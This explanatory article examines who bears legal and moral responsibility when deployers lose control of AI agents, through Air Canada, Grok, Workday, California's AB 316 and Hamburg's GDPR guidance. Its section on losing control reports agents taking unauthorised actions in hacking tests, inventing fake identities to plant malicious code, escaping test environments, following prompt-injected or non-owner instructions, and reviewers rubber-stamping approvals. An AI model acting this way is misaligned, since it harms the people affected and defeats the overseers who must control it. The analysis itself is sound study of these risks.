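# Who is responsible when a deployer loses control of an AI agent

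## What losing control of an AI agent means

An AI agent is a software system that runs on a language model, pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or program code. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the agent for its own purposes. A deployer loses control when the agent does something the deployer did not order, did not foresee or could not stop. It also loses control, less visibly, when the people meant to check the agent's proposals stop checking them. Often somebody else bears the damage. Who should answer for that damage can differ between data protection law, contract law, the law of compensation, criminal law and moral philosophy.

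"Loss of control" can also mean takeover by a very capable AI with the wrong goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says most writing on the subject is about this scenario. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence. Most disputes that reach courts and regulators involve losses of control short of takeover.

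### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot's text has no further effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can do damage itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast in its survey of 30 widely used agents. To be included, a product had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls in a row on its own, change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with vague instructions.

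IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, distinguishes the range of actions open to an agent, which depends mostly on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, meaning how far it works out its own steps. Deployers easily confuse the two, but they can give an agent a lot of one and little of the other. Agents are useful because of their autonomy. As *AI Agents are not ready* puts it, "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means," and most of the trouble comes from the means the system chooses.

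Suppose a housing association uses an agent to read tenants' repair requests, order the work and pay the invoices. A model developer trained the underlying language model. An agent builder added instructions, memory and tools. A platform hosts the agent and supplies the accounts, permission settings and logs. Other firms may provide individual tools, such as the payment service. The housing association is the deployer, and the housing officer who gives the agent its tasks is the user. If the agent sends a tenant's medical details to a plumber, the tenant is an affected outsider, whose only contract in the chain is with the association.

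One firm can fill several of these roles. Here, "developer" means the maker of either the model or the agent, which the EU's AI Act calls a "provider". Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents depended on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Effective control, and four ways to lose it

Effective control of an AI agent is the practical ability to limit what it can do, observe what it does, understand why, and stop it. A manager can have the formal right to switch an agent off without knowing how to do it.

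The best way to limit an agent is through its permissions. An agent that orders plumbing does not need tenants' medical notes, and it cannot leak them if it cannot open them. An instruction alone is a much weaker limit. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes an agent whose memory system dropped a user's instruction to suggest what it would archive or delete, but take no action until she said so.

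Observing an agent requires records that it cannot write itself. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues that overseers should watch the agent in real time through sources it cannot alter, rather than rely on its own account of its work. To understand an agent's decisions, specialists interviewed by Elsayed and Jones (2026) in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted a trace of the steps and tool calls behind them, because an ordinary log shows only inputs and outputs. IMDA advises deployers to prepare procedures for stopping a malfunctioning agent by taking it offline. Stopping an agent after a payment has left the bank is of limited use, so IMDA's framework also calls for human approval before irreversible actions.

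All four powers come in degrees, and different parties can hold them. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to a particular party, so one party can lose it while another still has it. The housing association may have none of these powers while the platform could end the session immediately.

The most ordinary way to lose control is to appoint a reviewer who approves everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests the company's coding agent made for permission to take risky steps. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request per session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the human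 check with an automatic one, and the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code. Still, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent put to them. People can evidently review an agent's work when there is something to think about, but a long run of small yes-or-no questions wears them out. The Hamburg authority's view of Article 22 turns on whether a reviewer in that position still makes the decision under EU data protection law.

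A deployer can also lose control when an agent uses forbidden means to reach its goal. Britain's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of agents' hacking skills, Live Science reports, and in 10 of them the agents took real-world actions that nobody had authorized. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to win over its maintainer. Some of the tasks were misconfigured so that the agent could not finish them as intended, and it looked for another way. Because these were hacking tests, the results don't show how often an office agent would misbehave. But an agent can act this way without malice, and on other kinds of task, if it treats an obstacle as part of the problem to solve. The breakouts from test environments in 2026 are the most serious known examples.

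An outsider can also take control of an agent. Language models read instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a web page or an email can act as a command. Security specialists call this prompt injection. For example, a fraudster posing as a plumber might write to the housing association's agent and include a line telling it to change the bank details on file. Sometimes an ordinary request is enough. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) includes a case in which an agent acted on a request from someone other than its owner, and finds that agents do not reliably behave as though they answered to their owners. It leaves open whether the owner, the person who triggered the action or the deploying organisation should bear responsibility.

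Finally, a deployer can lose control when its agent is part of a chain of agents that no one can reconstruct. One specialist told Elsayed and Jones about a company's agent dealing with a third party's agent, which had access to a fourth or fifth party that no one had authorised. Another asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Sharing an agent can also give people access they shouldn't have. If an employee who is allowed to see patient records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't, the colleague can then see the records. Elsayed and Jones held only ten interviews and work for a firm in the AI governance business, so the interviews are evidence of what worries practitioners, but not of how often it happens.

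### What "responsible" can mean

Go back to the tenant whose medical details reached the plumber. Who is responsible? There are at least four questions in there.

A data protection regulator wants to know who had to comply with the law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), that is chiefly the controller, meaning whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. An AI agent cannot be a controller. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the Spanish regulator treats an agent as a technical means whose autonomy does not change who has which legal duties. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, also holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, though it concedes that as the supply chain grows, it gets harder to tell who is a controller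 and who only processes data on another's behalf.

The tenant wants compensation, which a party may have to pay even if it did nothing wrong. A prosecutor would ask whom the state can punish. Criminal liability commonly requires knowledge or intent, and the association may well have had neither. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) notes that software can neither suffer nor carry guilt, so punishing it is pointless.

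Blame is a separate question, and the obvious person to blame is the housing officer who clicked "approve", perhaps for the fiftieth time that day. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls that position the "moral crumple zone", which AIhub summarises as the place in a system that absorbs the blame when the automation fails. An officer can end up there without having had the time or the authority to say no.

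### How the law moves a loss

Most of the later disputes depend on a few legal terms. Under fault liability, a party owes compensation only if it failed to take reasonable care. The tenant would have to show, for instance, that the association gave the agent access to medical notes for no good reason. What counts as careless depends on what people know at the time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that so many incidents are now public that a deployer knows, or ought to know, that agents exceed their instructions. Strict liability does not require fault. If a jurisdiction applies strict product liability to AI systems, the injured person need not prove negligence, but she must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

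Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by somebody else, as when an employer pays for what an employee did at work. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), if a court treats the agent like an employee, the agent's entire share of the fault passes to the deployer. The traditional test is control over how the work is done. A deployer that keeps the power to configure, constrain and terminate its agent probably meets that test, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The powers that make a deployer safer therefore also make it look more like an employer. The analogy may fail, however, because vicarious liability requires somebody else to have committed a wrong, and it is far from clear that software can commit one.

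Attribution means that the law treats the agent's statement or act as the deployer's own. If the association's agent orders a boiler, the association has bought a boiler, at least if the agent was acting within its scope. Recourse means that a party that has paid the victim may then recover some or all of the money from another responsible party, such as the agent builder. Between firms, this often depends on the terms of their contract.

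### The responsibility gap

All of this assumes that somebody in the chain can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap* makes the best-known argument that there may be nobody. It starts from the principle that a person is responsible only for what she controls, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. Under this principle, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for using it because the manual tells her how it will behave, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently.

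Matthias argues that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, in which no one meets the usual conditions of responsibility for a harm. He imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to pick its route. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the choice rested on experience the vehicle gathered after landing. Neither could have predicted the accident, so it would be unjust to hold either responsible. Matthias also thinks society will not give up such machines, because they do things that simpler ones cannot.

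Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, but strict liability does not depend on the kind of control he has in mind, so victims can be compensated even when no one is to blame. His machines are unpredictable because they keep learning while in use, whereas much of an AI agent's unpredictability comes from loose instructions and from what it encounters during a task. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies his argument to agents, noting that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control of an agent. That is a weaker claim than Matthias's. If several parties each have some control, the problem is how to divide responsibility among them, which is older and more tractable than the problem of having nobody to hold responsible.

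The standard reply is that people are responsible because they chose to deploy the system and set its permissions. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to a commander who launches an autonomous weapon that then kills the wrong person. He had the choice and foresight that responsibility requires, because he could have left the weapon switched off and knew that a system acting on its own might make mistakes. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) makes the same argument about organisations, which decide whether to deploy an agent, how much authority to grant it and which risks to accept. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the responsibility gap a mirage, because the machine can bear no responsibility and so designers, deployers and operators bear all of it.

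The reply does point to a human choice, but an earlier one. A deployer can know that an agent will make some mistakes without knowing that it will make this one. That general knowledge may be enough to make the deployer pay damages, but it will seldom be enough to convict anybody. The reply also assumes that the deployer knew roughly what it was deploying. Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 240 safety-related entries for the 30 agents they studied, and found no public information for 135 of them. Only four of the agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself.

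## Air Canada's chatbot and the defence that the AI acted on its own

When an AI system causes a loss, the company that deployed it may argue that the system, not the company, was responsible. The best-known ruling on this argument is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about the price of two flights.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the page where the airline explained that it did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt had also phoned the airline and been told that the reduced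 fare was about $380 each way. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for the two flights and applied for a refund on 17 November, which Air Canada refused. The following February an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Taken literally, the argument meant that the airline was not liable for what its human staff told customers either. The description of the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" comes from tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who was summarising what the argument amounted to. He called it a remarkable submission. He reasoned that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether a customer got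 it from a static page or a chatbot.

Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless in making the statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance cost money. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but that defence failed because it never produced them. Moffatt should have paid $979.48 for both flights, including taxes, so the damages were $650.88. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada owed $812.02.

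The decision is weak support for a general rule about AI. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. It decided the case from written submissions, between a customer without a lawyer and an airline represented by an employee, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. An airline that could show careful testing might have won, because Moffatt's claim depended on the airline having been careless, as well as on the chatbot's statement counting as the airline's own.

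The chatbot also only made a statement. A misleading statement causes harm when somebody relies on it, and the claim depended on that reliance. An AI agent that cancels a stranger's hotel booking harms the stranger without any such reliance. The point about the website is also hard to apply to agents, since an agent may work by logging in to other companies' sites. The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract for Air Canada. The damages were close to what the chatbot had promised, but they were compensation for a misleading answer.

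### Invented claims on Grok and Google

German courts have reached similar results for defamatory statements. In August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave a user on X a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with a supposedly high share of federal funding. Private donors finance Campact, according to heise's news report *LG Hamburg*. On 23 September Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025, case 324 O 461/25).

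The court gave the AI's authorship little weight. It reasoned that readers would not discount a factual claim just because an AI had written it, and that they would trust Grok's answers more because Grok had described them as based on facts. xAI was responsible for the posts because it operated the account and had made them its own by presenting them there, so the court did not have to decide whether Grok was an agent, an employee or a web page. It also did not have to find xAI careless, because it was ordering the company to stop, not to pay damages.

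The court issued an interim injunction without an oral hearing. xAI had the burden of proving the claim true and a chance to respond, but it submitted no evidence that it was. Heise noted that only a judgment in the main proceedings, then still pending, could set a precedent. The posts were public and on xAI's own account. A false answer in a private chat would be a harder case for a court that relied on how the operator had presented the statement.

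Six days later the same court ruled on an AI overview, the summary Google shows above its search results. The overview had invented harsh customer criticism of a company. Etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the court attributed the overview directly to Google but did not make Google liable for every error. Google had to act once the company showed concretely that the claim was false, and it had ignored the company's complaint. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over an overview that linked a publishing house to scams (LG München I, 2026). Google argued that the overview only reproduced other people's pages. According to Haufe's *Google ist für KI-generierte Texte unmittelbar verantwortlich*, the court replied that the algorithm evaluates and rewords what it finds, producing a new statement for which Google is responsible. A court that treats an AI's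 words as the company's own may therefore still have to decide when the company becomes liable for them.

### When an agent buys something nobody wanted

Agency law, which is much older than software, is the natural place to look for rules on responsibility for acts. An agent in this sense is a person who acts for somebody else, the principal, and can bind the principal by doing so. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, takes the elements of the relationship from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the common law. The principal agrees that the agent should act, and the agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The agent either agrees to do so or simply performs the service.

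Suppose the housing association lets its AI agent order repairs costing up to £500. A tenant reports that her flat is cold, and the agent orders a new boiler for £3,000. Does the association have to pay the supplier?

The purchase binds the association if the agent had actual authority, which covers what the principal has told the agent to do and whatever the job reasonably requires. The usual test is what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted, so loose instructions widen what an AI agent can do in its deployer's name. A clear £500 limit would rule out buying the boiler. But if the association's only instruction was to get the heating working before the weekend, it would have trouble denying that it had authorised the purchase.

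If the agent had no actual authority, the supplier can argue apparent authority, which depends on what the supplier could reasonably believe because of something the principal did. If the association opened a trade account, saved a payment card there and paid for the last dozen orders, the supplier has good reason to think that the next order is genuine. A spending limit in the AI agent's settings makes no difference, because the supplier cannot see it. But an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, and a supplier that receives an order for 400 boilers for a block of 12 flats should check with the association. The test is harder to apply when the supplier's own software accepts the order, because nobody at the supplier believed anything about the agent's authority. A court would then have to ask what a sensible supplier would have believed.

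The association can also become bound later by ratifying the purchase, which the law then treats as authorised from the start. It can ratify by conduct, such as having the boiler fitted and keeping it. But the association must know the important facts, so an automatic payment or a caretaker's signature on the delivery note should not be enough. If a manager reads the order confirmation and does nothing for a month, the supplier has a much better argument that the association ratified the purchase. A deployer that doesn't want the goods should say so as soon as it finds out about the order.

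This analysis borrows rules made for people, and some of them fit software badly. Software cannot consent to act for anyone. It cannot owe the association loyalty or obedience, and it is odd to ask what it reasonably believed. A supplier who deals with a human agent acting without authority can usually claim compensation from that person, but an AI agent cannot be sued and owns nothing, so the supplier bears the loss unless it has some other claim against the deployer.

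A comment in the Restatement avoids these problems by treating a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. On that view the association ordered the boiler itself, much as if an employee had typed the wrong number into a form. Rivers treated Air Canada's chatbot in the same way. This approach is simple but hard on deployers, who can't argue that an instrument exceeded its authority, because it has none. Apparent authority may be the best part of agency law to keep, since it depends on what the deployer did and what the outsider could see, and both can be judged for any kind of software.

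### Mobley v. Workday

Under the theory in *Mobley v. Workday*, the legal agent is the company that sells the software, so the objection that software cannot be a legal agent does not apply. Responsibility can then extend beyond the deployer to its vendor.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the core of his case go ahead in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

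The federal laws against discrimination at work define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that this makes employers liable for their agents but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. Lin disagreed. She reasoned that a company is an agent under these laws if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether software or a person does the rejecting. Many software vendors still fall outside this rule. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everybody over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

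Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer could not be sued for intentional discrimination unless it knew. In that case, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor were liable as an agent. Lin thought that Congress had closed this gap by including "any agent" in the definition of employer. Under her reading, employers also remain liable for hiring they have delegated.

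The agency argument is weakest on control. Agency law requires an agent to act under the principal's control, and it is not obvious that Workday does, because an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate. Chang answers that the employer keeps the right of control even if it seldom uses it, because it can reconfigure the tools, switch them off, audit their results, overrule them or end the contract. But business customers have several of these powers over almost any supplier. If those powers are enough, almost any supplier meets the control requirement, and whether a supplier is an agent depends almost entirely on which job the employer has handed over. Lin even treated loose control as a reason to hold Workday liable. An earlier appeal ruling had spared individual supervisors from liability, partly because employers who are liable already control how their staff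 behave. Lin saw no allegation that Workday's customers controlled its tools that tightly.

Chang expects the theory to survive the withdrawal of federal guidance on AI in hiring, because it rests on the wording of the statutes and on common law. Its reliance on that wording also limits where the theory applies, since the boiler supplier, or the tenant whose medical details reached a plumber, would be suing under laws that may not contain the same words.

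No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Lin's 2024 order assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval to a group claim for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have since joined. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In September the applicants asked for permission to sue as a class for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, arguing that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

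Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That may show how hard it is to tell who was screened, but it is not a comparison of rejection rates. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

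Workday's defence is nearly the opposite of Air Canada's. The airline tried to distance itself from its chatbot, while Workday says that human recruiters made the decisions. That defence should be stronger the more often the recruiters departed from the software's recommendations.

### California's AB 316

California has barred the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", in the words of the statute as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, added the rule to the state's Civil Code with effect from 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant sued for having "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, so it covers both developers and deployers. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* easily covers AI agents, since it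 includes any machine-based system, at whatever level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

The section removes a defence but does not create a new ground for suing, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence the bill leaves alone. The final text preserves every other affirmative defence and specifically mentions causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

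A defendant can still deny causation. If the plumber already knew about the tenant's illness from an earlier visit, the agent's message may have done her no harm. The defendant can also point to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", so that a court divides responsibility according to each party's share of the blame. The housing association could argue that the developer sold it a defective agent, and the developer could reply that the association should not have given the agent medical notes. Workday could still argue that its customers made the decisions, because those customers are other people or entities. Software is presumably neither, so the defendants cannot assign it a share of the fault. The section also does not mention contract terms that pass liability from a vendor to its customer.

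Foreseeability is harder to separate from the defence that California has barred. Under AB 316, a deployer may not argue that its agent caused the harm autonomously, but it may argue that no careful deployer could have foreseen what the agent would do. Both arguments rely on evidence that the agent is unpredictable, though a plaintiff can answer the second with test results, the developer's warnings or reports of earlier incidents. The outcome will then depend largely on how broadly the court describes the harm. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events. For example, anyone could have predicted that an agent with a payment card might buy something its deployer didn't want, even if nobody could have predicted that it would buy a particular boiler. If courts apply the same test to AI agents, the defence will be of little use to a deployer that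 gave its agent broad permissions. If they ask whether anyone could have foreseen the agent's precise behaviour, deployers will be able to present much of what AB 316 excludes as evidence about foreseeability.

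## The Hamburg authority's view on following a language model's output

Workday says that its customers' recruiters made the decisions. A company in the European Union that makes the same claim about its own staff may have to prove it, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Hamburg's data protection authority takes the view that an employee who goes along with a language model's proposal may not have made the decision. A deployer whose reviewers are too busy to assess the proposals could therefore be making automated decisions without knowing it.

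The authority is called HmbBfDI, an abbreviation of the German title of its head, Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information.

### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, divides this into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have one of these effects on the person.

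Suppose the housing association has 60 flats to let in a new building and 600 applicants. Its AI agent reads the applications and recommends accepting 60 people and rejecting 540. A housing officer goes through the rejections and approves them.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The letter refusing the applicant a flat is plainly a decision. It is less obvious whether the agent's earlier recommendation, which she never sees, is one too.

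Everything the agent does with an application counts as "automated processing". Profiling is the kind that evaluates something about a person, such as her finances or reliability. It is harder to determine whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing. In joint guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities rejected the reading that one click by an employee is enough to make a decision human. They wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data.

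Cancelling a tenancy or refusing a state benefit changes a person's legal position. Turning down an applicant for a flat may not, because she had no right to the flat, but it probably affects her in a similarly significant way if she needs somewhere to live. An agent's decision to send a plumber on Tuesday rather than Wednesday has neither effect.

When all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. She doesn't have to object first, because the Court reads the "right" in Article 22(1) as a prohibition. A decision outside Article 22 must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* points out that courts and regulators also apply transparency duties and the principle of fairness to automated decisions.

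### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and supplies the score to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down a loan applicant, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. When the authority declined to act, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

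The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision. In case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023, the Court answered that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Although the bank formally decided whether to lend, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

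The Court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not invoke Article 22 against either the bank or SCHUFA, even though together they had made a decision that was automated in substance. The bank could say that its refusal was not solely automated because an employee had signed it, and SCHUFA could say that it had not refused anyone.

A person subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA had that information but said it had made no decision, so it would not have owed the applicant an explanation. The bank generally didn't have the information. The Court treated the score as the decision, which placed the duty on SCHUFA, the firm that could comply.

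The ruling applies only if the lender draws strongly on the score, and the Court didn't set a percentage or any other test for that. In the German version, which is the authentic one because German was the language of the case, the contract must depend "maßgeblich" on the score, which is perhaps closer to "decisively". The Court also didn't describe what a bank employee would have to do for the decision to become her own. Hamburg's authority has tried to explain what that would take.

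### What Hamburg has written, and what it does itself

On 13 November 2023, more than three weeks before the judgment, the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) published its *Checklist for the use of LLM-based chatbots* (2023) as advice to companies and public authorities. Its twelfth point, which cites no case, advises that humans should generally make any decision with legal effect, and that otherwise the requirements of Article 22 apply. Staff who accept a chatbot's proposals must have "an actual scope for decision-making". They can lose it if they cannot follow how the chatbot reached a proposal and so are bound to it in practice, or if they lack the time and resources to scrutinise results and so accept them unchecked.

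Both problems concern the employee's situation more than her attitude. A conscientious officer with 20 seconds for each file is in much the same position as a lazy one, and her manager put her in that position.

HmbBfDI's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), a press release issued on the day of the SCHUFA ruling, argues that the Court's reasoning applies to many AI systems. A computer-generated suggestion can count as a decision in its own right if it plays a decisive role in what follows. The authority's examples are software that pre-sorts applications and software that identifies patients suited to a medical study. Whoever makes the final decision needs expertise and enough time to scrutinise the machine's proposal, and must be able to understand its logic and override it. According to the authority, developers must make their systems transparent, and users must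 learn how a system works and check its output in each case.

Only some of this is in the judgment. The release presents the ability to understand and override the machine's logic as essential under the Court's new standards, but the Court set no standard for reviewers. It also describes SCHUFA's score as an automated decision without mentioning that this depends on how the lender uses the score. And it lists consent and contracts as the exceptions but leaves out decisions authorised by law, which is probably the exception that matters most to public authorities. The release was written within hours of the judgment and deserves some leniency, but a deployer should not read it as a summary of the decision.

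The authority's view later applied to its own work too, when in November 2025 it began to introduce LLMoin, the Hamburg city administration's language model chatbot, in its own office. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026), its activity report for the year, describes an audit of the system that ran from 2023 to October 2025. The pilot excluded personal data. From 2024 the city allowed ordinary personal data, but not sensitive categories such as health data or data about minors. The authority had no fundamental objections at the end of the audit.

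The Hamburg authority needed the help because complaints rose by 62% in 2025 to 4,220, according to SAT.1 REGIONAL's *Beschwerden zu Datenschutz in Hamburg steigen auf Rekordwert* (2026). One reason was that people were using AI tools to learn about their rights and write their complaints.

At first the authority's staff could not put personal data into their prompts. According to the activity report, LLMoin serves purely as a language tool and neither makes decisions nor generates proposals for them. Both the city's instructions and the authority's own forbid staff to use it for decision-making within the meaning of Article 22.

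By November 2026 the authority was using the chatbot LLMoin to draft letters in complaint cases. Infobae (2026) describes the authority's nine-page case study of 5 November. Staff must first read the whole file themselves and may not rely on an AI summary of it. They then decide what kind of letter to send and which arguments to include. The chatbot, which currently runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, helps to write and arrange the letter only after they have made these decisions, and they must check every draft. It may not decide complaints or make legal assessments. Staff handle cases that need a high level of protection, such as complaints about psychotherapy practices or criminal proceedings, without the chatbot.

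The practice in the authority's own office is stricter than the checklist, which lets employees accept a chatbot's proposals as long as they have room to reject them. In the office, the employee decides before the chatbot writes anything. That order keeps the office well outside the scope of Article 22 and avoids the risk that a confident first draft shapes the employee's opinion of the file. The chatbot can still change an employee's mind by asking about considerations the employee seems to have missed, but it would have to ask many one-sided questions before anyone could say that it had decided the complaint.

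The drawback is that the authority saves time only on writing, while a deployer usually wants an agent to save its staff the reading. The housing association bought its agent so that nobody would have to go through 600 applications from scratch, but under Hamburg's procedure an officer would still have to.

The authority's checklist, press release, annual report and case study are not law and bind nobody outside the authority. They do indicate how it is likely to use its powers, which include ordering a company to stop processing data and fining it. In 2025 it fined a financial company €492,000 over automated decisions on credit card applications (Clyde & Co, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000*, 2025). A company can challenge such an order or fine in court. Article 22 binds organisations like the housing association across the EU,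 and national courts must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation of it, but they need not accept the authority's reading of SCHUFA.

### Does SCHUFA apply inside one organisation?

They might well hesitate, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate firms, and the Court described the danger of circumvention in a situation with three parties: the agency, the lender and the applicant. When an organisation runs a language model for its own purposes, there are only two parties.

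There are two separate arguments for applying Article 22 to a rubber-stamped rejection. The first is that the housing officer contributed nothing, so the association's final decision was solely automated. This is the argument of the 2018 guidelines, and Hamburg's checklist comes close to it. The second is that the agent's recommendation was already the decision, because the officer drew strongly on it. This is the SCHUFA argument, and the press release relies on it.

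The SCHUFA argument is hardly needed when an officer merely rubber-stamps a model's output within one organisation. The association cannot point to another firm that made the decision. If its officer didn't decide, the association decided by machine, and the applicant knows whom to hold to account. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result before SCHUFA, in an April 2023 ruling on Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered this review little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

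The SCHUFA argument matters when the officer does contribute something to the decision. Suppose she spends two minutes on each file, has full authority to disagree, and follows the agent's recommendation 97% of the time. It would be unfair to call her a rubber stamp, but she may still draw strongly on what the agent recommends. The word "solely" in Article 22 has to exclude some decisions, and almost any good advisory software strongly influences the people it advises. If drawing strongly on a recommendation is enough for Article 22 to apply, the article covers far more ordinary office decisions than its wording suggests.

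By contrast, the Court interpreted "decision" broadly because Article 22 is meant to protect people from the risks of automated assessment, and an applicant faces those risks whether one company or two handle her file. *When is a decision automated*, an article about migration and asylum procedures, argues that the legal definitions fail to capture systems that assist human deciders without replacing them. It favours supplementing the concept of an automated decision with a classification of such systems over continuing to argue about whether each one qualifies.

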